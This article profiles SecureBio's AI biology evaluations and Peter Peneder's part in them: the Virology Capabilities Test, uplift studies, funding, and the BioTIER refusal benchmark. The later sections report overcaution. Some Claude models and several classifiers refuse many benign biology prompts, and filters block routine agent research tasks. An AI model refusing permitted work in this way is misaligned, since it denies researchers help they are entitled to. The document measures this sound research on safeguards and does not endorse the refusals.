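# Peter Peneder and SecureBio's measurement of AI systems' biology capabilities

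## SecureBio's AI team, its reasons for measuring, and Peneder's role

SecureBio is a non-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. One of its two research groups, Detection, looks for dangerous pathogens in genetic sequence data. The other, the AI group, measures the biology knowledge and skills of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude) and how well their safeguards block requests for dangerous help. Peter Peneder is a senior research scientist in the AI group and one of nine authors on BioTIER, its 2026 test of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and still answer harmless ones. He is not an author on most of the group's published measurements, including its best-known work, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of April 2025, which tests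 how well models troubleshoot virology experiments.

### How the programme began and grew

Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, says the AI group began because companies building frontier models wanted help working out what their models could do in biology. SecureBio started a programme for them on a very small budget, he recalls in a note accompanying Seth Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. Mueller met Donoughe, then a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago who built computational models of how cells signal and form tissues, in February 2024 and chose him to lead the programme within a few meetings. Jasper Götting, a virologist by training, arrived that spring to co-lead the VCT.

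SecureBio's concern seems to predate the programme. Its *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists two papers from 2023. One is on whether language models could widen access to risky biotechnology, and the other is on whether releasing the weights of future models (the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter them) would put pandemic agents within many people's reach. So the firms' requests probably explain why SecureBio began to build tests, but not why it cared about the question.

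In 2025 the group tripled its headcount. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe a move from one-off projects to reusable tests: the VCT, three private question sets on molecular biology, human pathogens and rare specialist knowledge, and two suites in which an AI agent uses software tools to work through multi-step tasks. The group also began giving developers training datasets and lists of dangerous topics to help them filter hazardous material out of a model's initial training text. Mueller and Donoughe write that this work directly informed the design of several frontier models, which they do not name.

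By July 2026 Donoughe had handed the directorship to Götting and was moving to RAND, an American policy research institute, to work on preparing for the disruption that advanced AI may bring. He remains a senior adviser to SecureBio. Mueller filled the posts under Götting from inside the group. Andrew Liu heads applied research, Jon Sanders heads foundational research (including the laboratory projects), and Samira Nedungadi heads engineering.

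### The case for measuring

Growing a virus in cell culture, or working out why an attempt has failed, takes a person years of practice. That scarcity has been a protection in itself, because few people who might want to start a pandemic have the training. SecureBio's evidence that the scarcity is ending comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that score different models in the same way. A raw benchmark score means little by itself. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reached 52% on the VCT, and on most examinations that would be a mediocre mark. The number becomes informative next to an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same benchmark: GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist who had taken the test. (SecureBio often gives each specialist only part of a benchmark, so the human side of such a comparison can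 be thinner than it sounds.)

The first problem Donoughe lists for his successors is that expert baselines are useful only for a limited time. Once models outperform the best scientists, nobody can write harder questions or vouch for the answers. He proposes asking a model to predict the result of an original experiment, then running the experiment and comparing the two. He concedes that this does not work for a new idea, theory or research direction, whose value may take years to show, and that the most consequential science is of this kind.

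Skill in virology is also dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or methods can serve beneficial research or cause harm. Advice that rescues a failed virus culture is as useful to someone with bad intentions as to a vaccine laboratory. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioTIER* that biomedical research runs to tens of millions of published articles, of which only a tiny fraction deals with matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or getting around biosecurity checks. A model that refused anything touching on pathogens would cut researchers, clinicians and teachers off from work outside that fraction, while a permissive model would leave the dangerous fraction open to everybody. To avoid both problems, a developer has to know how much hazardous competence its model has and whether it refuses the right requests.

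SecureBio wants its measurements to inform decisions about when a model needs stronger safeguards. It looks at whether a model can help reconstruct known dangerous agents, which would enable more people to attempt it, and whether a model can provide scientific insight that could contribute to new threats. Developers can use the results in their responsible scaling policies, which are published rules that tie a company's safeguards to what its models can do.

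Marshall and colleagues describe how Anthropic applied such rules to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The company applied stronger protections because it had evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known types of biological weapon. It also judged that the model fell short of a higher threshold, which concerns help to experts and novel weapons. A developer could not distinguish between these two levels with only a vague impression that its model was "good at biology".

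Governments need measurements too. The European Union's AI Act has imposed obligations on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and Marshall and colleagues expect these to push providers towards more formal and standardised risk analysis. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), including Donoughe and Nedungadi, argue that outsiders can judge a developer's decision only if they can see what it was based on. Their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, asks developers to disclose what their evaluations test, how they ran them and how the results affected their decisions.

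The details matter because a result holds only for the set-up tested. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), which convenes a working group on biological evaluations, defines the system under test as including the model and its prompts, settings, software tools and safeguards. A model with its safety filters switched off may answer a question that the public version would block, and both results can be correct but relevant to different risks.

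None of this establishes that a model makes anyone more dangerous. That depends on its uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, some of them at SecureBio, uses people who have only the internet as the baseline, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A model can score very well on a benchmark and still give little uplift if the person using it asks the wrong questions or cannot put the answers into practice. Measuring uplift directly takes human participants and, for the most relevant skills, a laboratory. Marshall and colleagues call such studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and conclude that they cannot replace tests of the models themselves. That is a fair practical reason to rely on benchmarks, but Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that how benchmark performance translates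 into real-world risk "remains an open question".

Sceptics often point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists learn by doing and seldom write down. If most laboratory skill is tacit, a model trained on text should be of limited use to a beginner, however well it answers questions. Donoughe thinks this objection is overrated. He writes that scientists in SecureBio's studies have tended to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it is to put what they know into words. He gives no data for this in his essay, and he treats how much expertise can never be written down as an empirical question that the group is still working on.

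Some evidence comes from a 2025 laboratory study of uplift by a group called Active Site. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' transcripts to find out why the models had not uplifted novices. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This supports Donoughe's case somewhat. Better models could give better advice, so the 2025 result is poor grounds for confidence that later models won't uplift novices. The finding does not show how far a novice with good advice would get before a lack of practical skill became the problem.

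### Who pays for the work

The companies whose models SecureBio tests are also its customers. Several frontier developers license its evaluations to use in their own decisions about models. SecureBio has also worked with developers on expert baselines, quality control for evaluations and pre-release assessments of models, the most recent being SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on an OpenAI model. SecureBio asks the developer to cover the costs of some assessments and takes no money for others.

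More industry money comes through the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety. It supported the construction of the VCT and in 2025 made several more grants, for research on AI agents, operational security work and follow-up to earlier pilot studies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has made a multi-year grant that pays for hiring, technical investment and longer-range planning. Of the funding SecureBio describes, this grant is the closest to general support. Coefficient Giving and Sentinel Bio, another funder, also helped pay for BioTIER, and several AI firms offset part of its development cost.

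Two governments are also clients. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that works with developers on testing AI models, gave SecureBio a contract for research and development on biological evaluations. The second contract, with the European Commission's AI Office, supports the AI Act. SecureBio works on it in a consortium under FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, with SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The consortium studies how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over three years, SecureBio (2026) expects to fit existing tests such as the VCT into the Commission's assessment framework, develop new tests for threats they miss, check quality and collect expert baselines, and build software to run evaluations consistently.

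SecureBio has a conflict of interest because it takes money from firms it evaluates, and it publishes rules to contain this. It accepts no funding that depends on results, and it discloses any payment in its public reports. Developers see a report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. For BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the writing, and did not review the manuscript before submission. These rules limit direct influence over findings, but SecureBio still depends on developers to invite it back and give it access, and there are few frontier developers to work for. Its grants and government contracts presumably make that pressure easier to resist.

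### What the record shows of Peneder

Peneder mentors for MATS, a research fellowship that places people entering AI safety with established researchers. The MATS profile *Peter Peneder* describes him as a senior research scientist who builds evaluations of the biological risk that frontier models pose. MATS also lists his colleagues Götting, Nelly Mak and Bryce Cai as mentors. Mak is also a senior research scientist, and Cai is an engineer who co-wrote one of the agent benchmarks. Peneder studied molecular biology and bioinformatics at the University of Vienna, where his doctoral research applied machine learning to cancer diagnostics, according to *Peter Peneder* on The Org, a site that collects company staff pages.

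His clearest contribution is to BioTIER, where he is third of nine authors. First author Eleanor Marshall and colleagues credit him and six others with writing, reviewing, editing and approving the prompts. He alone did the qualitative analysis of the metadata (the descriptive labels that accompany each prompt), and he produced the figures with Marshall. The idea and the funding came from Donoughe and Götting, who oversaw the project with Marshall. Marshall and Pedro Medeiros, the second author, coordinated the subject-matter experts who helped write the prompts.

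Marshall, Jacob Kaffey, Faith Rovenolt and Mac Walker did the testing itself, so Peneder's credit covers the benchmark's content and analysis but not the models' scores on it.

Peneder is not one of the VCT's nine authors, and he is not listed as an author on either of the two agent benchmarks. Neither profile says when he joined SecureBio, so he may be absent from the VCT only because he came later. SecureBio publishes the group's recent posts under its own name, including the GPT-6.2 Astra report and *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which announced regular re-runs of the benchmark he helped write. He may have worked on either, but being on the team is not evidence that he did.

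The Org profile also lists a project to benchmark how well AI models predict the outcomes of biological experiments. Donoughe proposes this kind of test for models that have surpassed the experts. The profile is undated and does not name the benchmark, so it is unclear from it how far the work has progressed or whether Peneder is still involved.

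## Written questions: the Virology Capabilities Test and its successors

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) gives AI models 322 questions. Each describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what the researcher should do. Virologists often ask colleagues similar questions, for example by showing pictures of a failing cell culture to people who have used the method for longer and asking what to try next.

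### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. They needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without either side knowing the other's identity. SecureBio also removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 contain an image and 101 are text only.

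The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining methods are all standard and used daily in beneficial research, and SecureBio says explicitly that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such. The worry about misuse therefore rests on the inference that a model good at troubleshooting ordinary virus experiments would probably be good at troubleshooting dangerous ones too, which is a sensible default but not something the VCT tests.

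The answer format makes the test much harder than an ordinary multiple-choice examination. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer describes running SecureBio's tests on its own model, sets out the rule. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no incorrect one. There is no partial credit. If $S_i$ is the set of correct statements in question $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model selects, its accuracy over $N$ questions is

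$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_i = S_i],$$

where the indicator is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise.

On a question with six statements, three of them correct, a model that selects those three plus one wrong one scores zero. Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right answer about 1.6% of the time (1 in 64), compared with 25% for random guessing on an ordinary four-option question. With ten statements, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

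The same rule can give low scores to people with respectable knowledge. A person who judged each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 22% to 23% of such questions right. At 92% per statement, the score would be about 61%. This example is simplified, because real questions vary in length and real errors cluster, but its results are close to the actual scores of experts in 2025 (about 22%) and the best models now (about 61%). The experts' low score does not mean that they knew little about their field.

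### The 2025 result

SecureBio gave each virologist in the comparison questions tailored to their declared specialties. The virologists averaged 22.1% with internet access. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

That percentile is the share of virologists whom o3 outscored. Each virologist had answered a different selection of questions, so SecureBio compared each one with o3 on that selection alone, rather than comparing the overall scores of 43.8% and 22.1%. For example, if a virologist got five out of 20 questions right and o3 got nine of the same 20, o3 outscored that virologist. The design favours the virologists, since each is tested in their own area of expertise. But when a selection is short, the result depends a lot on luck. On a later SecureBio test, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert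 but one, who had answered only two questions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the 81st percentile and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the 75th. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the result. That model came out before the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so that technique can't explain how models first beat the median virologist.

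In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The top score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period. Justen is also an author of the VCT, so this is not an independent check on the test.

Individual experts did worse than SecureBio had expected. Its explanation is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that a single virologist is worse than expected at identifying this consensus. A model trained on papers, patents and online forums has learned something like the opinion of the whole field. If that is right, it would be fairer to compare models with groups of virologists than with individuals. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant for this comparison.

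The answer keys may also contain errors, which would matter more as scores rise. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. The models could be right on some of these, in which case a perfect score would require repeating the experts' mistakes.

### Current scores, and what refusals do to them

GPT-5.5 scored 52%, making it the second model to outscore every specialist, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61%, about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. It is at the top of SecureBio's chart, alongside Claude Opus 5.5.

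GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, the updated version of the test. SecureBio describes VCT-v2 as more resistant to shortcuts, presumably cues that let a model find the right answer without knowing the virology. The matching scores are some evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra did not rely heavily on such cues in the original test.

Later sources cite 279 questions instead of 322 because they are describing VCT-v2, released in July 2026, which has 172 questions with images and 107 without. The expert baseline has also moved from 22.1% to 21.6%, but the new version isn't the cause, because the lower figure appears on SecureBio's chart for the original VCT. SecureBio gives no reason there for the change, which is too small to affect any comparison with current models. Reflection AI uses 21.1%, the experts' score on the text-only part of VCT-v2.

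The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are refusal-corrected: SecureBio calculated accuracy only on the questions the model did not refuse. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 48 correctly. Its refusal-corrected score is 48 out of 80, or 60%, while its delivered score, which counts refusals as incorrect, is 48%. The corrected score is the better guide to what the model may be able to answer, and so to what somebody might extract by getting around its safeguards, while the delivered score is closer to what a user gets from that version of the model. Even the delivered score would not describe the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because SecureBio tested a variant with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off.

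Correcting scores for refusals can mislead when a model refuses many questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, which may have been unusually easy. SecureBio fades a model's point on its charts when refusals exceed 25%, and on the human pathogen chart it adds a warning sign when they exceed 90%.

Developers don't all score refusals the same way. Reflection AI counts a refusal as a wrong answer on three of the four SecureBio question sets it uses, so its figures can understate the knowledge of a model that often refuses to answer. SecureBio now publishes its own results for nine companies' models on a public dashboard. It tests every model with the same procedure so that such differences don't affect the comparison.

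### The companion tests

SecureBio built three more question sets to cover what the VCT omits.

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers the routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, which the VCT excludes by design. It indicates whether a model has the basic knowledge needed to give more specialised help. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that an expert panel identified as especially concerning for misuse, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses.

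In World-Class Biology (WCB), the model writes a free answer about an advanced research problem instead of choosing from a list of statements. A grader checks the answer against a rubric of points it must contain and errors it must avoid. The model can't guess from a list, but its score depends on the grader. Reflection AI used a majority vote of three other AI models as the grader.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 | Beam |
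|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322, of which 221 have images | 22.1% | 52.0% | not tested |
| VCT-v2, text-only part | 107 of 279 | 21.1% | not tested | 52% |
| HPCT | 100, text only | 31% | 64.7% | 61% |
| MBCT | 200, text only | 33% | 56.2% | 48.5% |
| WCB | 96, text only, free answers | 14% | 53.2% | 37.9% |

The expert reference scores for HPCT and MBCT are just high enough to beat the median expert, while the WCB score is high enough to beat the mean.

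Reflection AI has released the weights of its model Beam and compared it with 12 other open-weight models. All 13 beat the expert reference on HPCT, scoring from 48.3% to 61%. These results are arguably more worrying than another record by a closed model, because a developer cannot enforce a filter on a copy running on someone else's computer.

Progress among the leading models has become less uniform across the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68% on WCB and about 60% on MBCT. GPT-6.2 Astra then improved on VCT and, modestly, on HPCT, but scored lower than earlier models on WCB and MBCT.

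### Reception

Developers quickly adopted the tests. Mueller and Donoughe write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks in their risk frameworks or in model cards, the documents that describe a new model and its testing. Ho and Berg (2025) independently support part of this claim in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' practices for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They found that the VCT was among the three published benchmarks that model cards used most for biological risk.

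Reflection AI rated its model Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", although Beam scored highest on HPCT among the models the company compared, at nearly twice the expert reference. The company considered agent tasks and refusal tests alongside the question sets, and it noted that none of the knowledge scores measures whether the model improves anyone's laboratory work.

Mueller and Donoughe also report coverage in *Time* and say that the VCT came up throughout a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on 17 December 2025. The written record supports a weaker claim. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025) cited the VCT as evidence that some language models now outperform expert virologists, and asked Congress to fund CAISI to track AI's benefits and risks in biology with benchmarks. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on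 AI and Biotechnology* quotes several exchanges from the hearing. None mentions the test, but these are only excerpts.

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the VCT with SecureBio, drew the most alarming conclusion. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that public models with these skills raise biological risk by orders of magnitude, because until now a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had them, while hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot. It recommends filters by default, full access for vetted researchers, and no expert-level virology agents for unvetted users. Its figures differ slightly from SecureBio's, with 57 contributing virologists and o3 in the 95th percentile.

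The restrictions may well be sensible, but the arithmetic assumes that everyone with access to a model would score as well as the model does. The VCT does not measure how much access to a model improves a person's performance.

### Whether a high score means real help

Ho and Berg think the VCT is substantially more informative about biological risk than the other two common benchmarks, because it tests practical know-how instead of published facts. In their view, a low score would be good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Skeptics can accept every VCT result and still argue that the real obstacles are physical: hands-on skill, and a well-equipped laboratory that is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think the skeptics overstate some of this, but agree that no question-and-answer test can settle the matter.

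Another doubt is whether a novice would know what to ask. SecureBio concedes that asking a detailed troubleshooting question already takes some expertise. It argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems that follow.

Zhang and colleagues tested this part of the argument on computers in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the February 2026 study with SecureBio co-authors. Novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But novices with a model did worse than models working alone, so a benchmark score is likely to overstate what a beginner obtains,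 even on tasks done at a computer.

The laboratory evidence is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the Active Site trial whose transcripts were read by researchers at SecureBio and RAND. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resembled a viral genetics workflow. In the model group, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. With groups of roughly equal size, that is about four people compared with five.

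Almost nobody finished in either group, so the main comparison could have detected only a very large effect, and it doesn't prove that models don't help. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that access to a model multiplied success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial counts against the claim that mid-2025 models, which already beat most virologists on the VCT, could turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about current models, whose VCT scores are far higher.

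The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured whether novices could find correct answers, while Hong and colleagues measured whether novices could make experiments work. Nobody has shown how much of the gain in finding correct answers carries over to laboratory work when the model's advice improves. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be the most direct way to find out.

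Uplift to experts may also matter more than uplift to novices. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's biologists judged that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement. This is weak evidence, because it is a qualitative finding by a few employees without a control group. But somebody who already knows how to run a laboratory faces fewer of the physical obstacles that skeptics cite, and would more easily spot a model's mistakes.

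SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part in the VCT whether a model that performed this well would speed up their research. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using language models in their work at the time.

Researchers now study the gap between test scores and real-world danger. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, announced a review largely about what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far they are from estimating real-world risk. SecureBio does not claim to have closed this gap, and Mueller and Donoughe made it a main focus of the group's work for 2026.

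## Refusal tests and experiment prediction: the work that bears Peneder's name

BioTIER, the benchmark Peneder co-wrote, measures whether a model answers at all, while SecureBio's question sets measure how well it answers. Developers can make a model refuse too much or too little, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces the benchmark to measure how close each model comes to refusing only what it should.

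### What BioTIER contains

Fifteen specialists with PhDs in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity wrote the 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed unanimous approval. SecureBio then checked for gaps in coverage, and the specialists wrote more prompts to fill them. The prompts vary in tone, length and directness, so a model shouldn't be able to do well just by reacting to alarming words.

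| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of topics with the highest risk of catastrophic misuse | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who check that safeguards work |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
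| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The 398 prompts in the first two sets make up BioTIER-refuse, and the other 144 make up BioTIER-permit. Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove the Catastrophe Avoidance material from training data.

The middle set makes the refusal score a little hard to interpret. If a developer followed the paper's advice and let its model answer all 149 of those prompts for verified scientists, the model would refuse at most 249 of the 398 prompts for those users, a score of 63%. So a high score is the right target only for a service open to the general public. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that separate access is hard to run, because people can share or fake credentials and an identity check doesn't reveal intent. Anthropic has set up a similar access programme with the US government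 for the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, though there is no sign that it is based on BioTIER.

Peneder's analysis of the metadata presumably covers the ratings of how detailed, creative, skilled and practical each prompt is. Two Gemini models rated every prompt three times against a rubric.

The ratings show that the benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, mainly because many are deliberately high-level questions about risky subjects. A model that simply refused long, practical requests could therefore do fairly well on both parts without understanding the biology. Some benign prompts are detailed requests for laboratory help, which limits the problem, but each benign theme has only six prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026), another test of biological research prompts, avoids this problem by using sets of three prompts that share the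 same framing and differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk class.

### Why it takes two scores

A model that refuses every prompt scores 100% on BioTIER-refuse and 0% on BioTIER-permit, and a model that answers every prompt gets the reverse. A perfect score on one part of the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. Pooling the prompts would not help either. BioTIER has more hazardous prompts than benign ones, so the model that refuses everything would get 398 of 542 right, or 73%.

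*RefusalBench* uses a statistic called Youden's J to measure how well a model discriminates between levels of risk. Applied to BioTIER, with $r$ as the share of hazardous prompts refused and $p$ as the share of benign prompts answered, it would be

$$J = r + p - 1.$$

Both useless models get $J = 0$, and a perfect model gets 1. The statistic counts a refused homework question and an answered weapons question as equally bad, which is hard to defend when answering the weapons question could contribute to a catastrophe. It is useful for checking whether a model distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones at all, but it is a poor way to choose between two models that do.

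Marshall and colleagues call both of their BioTIER scores "compliance", by which they mean that the model handled the prompt correctly. This is confusing because the word usually means that a model did what the user asked. A model with 96% compliance on BioTIER-refuse refused 96% of the hazardous prompts.

BioTIER counts refusals from both model-level safeguards, where the developer has trained the model itself to refuse, and system-level classifiers, which are separate filters that block hazardous requests or answers. If no filter blocks the request or answer, three small AI models vote on whether the response contains the specific information the user requested. An answer with warnings still counts as an answer, but vague general information counts as a refusal. The three models agreed on about 96% of the responses they graded.

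BioTIER does not check whether the answers are correct. Some will be wrong or useless, so Marshall and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on the information a model gives away. That bound applies only to single, straightforward requests in English. BioTIER does not yet cover long conversations, other languages or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), any of which might extract more.

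### Results for 52 models

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026, running every prompt ten times. Refusal rates for hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%. The highest rate from any other developer was 80.2%, for xAI's Grok 4.20, and the highest for an open-weight model was 47.1%, for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B. Rates also varied widely within companies. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, because the company concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models.

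Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. The main exceptions were the same Claude models that led on refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the other heavily safeguarded Claude models answered between 86% and 89%.

The strictest models over-refused the most, but not every gain in safety makes a model less useful. Grok 4.20 refused four-fifths of the hazardous prompts and still answered more than 95% of the benign ones. When Marshall and colleagues re-ran four models on 2 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on benign prompts had changed by no more than about two points. Models seem to lose usefulness mainly when developers try to catch nearly every hazardous prompt.

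SecureBio attributes most of the over-refusal to judgement calls near the edge of risk, and this is mostly right. Of the 33 benign prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused, 23 came from themes that SecureBio deliberately placed close to that edge. The other ten were on ordinary subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology, and a researcher refused help with one of those has a legitimate complaint. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

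A single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that each of the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Marshall and colleagues leave it unnamed for safety reasons.

Most hazardous prompts got an answer from at least one publicly available model, so strict refusals by one developer protect only partially. SecureBio makes a similar point about open-weight models, which it estimates are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. On that estimate, strict refusals by a leading closed model mostly just delay access to hazardous answers.

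### How the scores change after release

In the July re-run, GPT-5.5 also fell from 67.2% to 52.3% on hazardous prompts, and Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 held steady. A developer's launch documents can therefore be out of date within weeks, which is why SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly.

Its first month of regular results, from 6 October to early November 2026, showed two large changes:

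| Model | Date | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October | 88.5% | 97–99% | about 0.86 |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November | about 80% | 97–99% | about 0.78 |

In both cases the number of requests blocked by filters changed, which suggests that the system-level classifiers were responsible, not the models. Anthropic said in a model card on 9 November that it had continued to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers flag.

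Opus 5.5 did improve, but even its later score is about 20 points below that of the worst of the 52 models in the paper. Boundary cases can't fully explain the earlier score. At 37.3%, the model refused about 90 of the 144 benign prompts. Only 60 of the 144 belong to the close-to-boundary themes, so at least 30 of the refusals must have been on ordinary biology. SecureBio's July summary, that over-refusal was a minority problem, was fair for the field as a whole but does not describe this model in October.

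Anthropic had already been working on the problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update to another model, Claude Fable 5, cut biology-related "fallbacks" by about 85% in the company's own tests. In a fallback, the system switches to a less capable model. The reduction is compatible with Opus 5.5's low October score, even though Anthropic describes its recent models' safeguards as similar. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results probably make up much of the traffic on Anthropic's products, whereas a high proportion of BioTIER-permit's questions were chosen because they are hard to classify.

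### The dispute over blocked research

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), who work at American Wetware and LatchBio, give more weight to the drawbacks of refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Harmon Bhasin is also an author of one of SecureBio's agent benchmarks. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a senior author of the paper, says of using frontier AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration" (LatchBio, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*).

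Their benchmark gives AI agents 61 Routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 Red-Team tasks, which are fictional projects with a concealed hazard. One Routine task involves a snake toxin and resembles antivenom research. The wording of the Red-Team tasks looks innocent, and an agent can find the hazard only by analysing attached material such as a sequence file.

Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the legitimate Routine tasks than of the Red-Team tasks, which concealed hazards. Filters caused most refusals; with GPT-5.5, they blocked 40% of Routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

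This appears to conflict with BioTIER, on which GPT-5.5 answered at least 98% of benign prompts at about the same time. The results differ largely because the two benchmarks count different requests as legitimate. Wintermute and colleagues say their Routine tasks are not perfectly safe and a developer could reasonably refuse some of them. Many probably resemble BioTIER's middle set, where refusing a member of the public is the correct response. An agent also has more chances to trigger a filter, since a refusal at any step can end the task.

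The hazardous halves also differ in where the danger lies, which is mostly in the text of the request for BioTIER and in the data for a Red-Team task. A filter that reads prompts could catch nearly all of the dangerous BioTIER requests and miss most of the dangerous Red-Team tasks.

The measurements therefore don't contradict each other. The disagreement is about who should have to prove they can be trusted before getting help with dual-use research, and neither benchmark can resolve it. BioTIER proposes verification, which would satisfy many of the scientists Boyle speaks for if it existed on a large scale. Until it does, strict filters will hinder their work.

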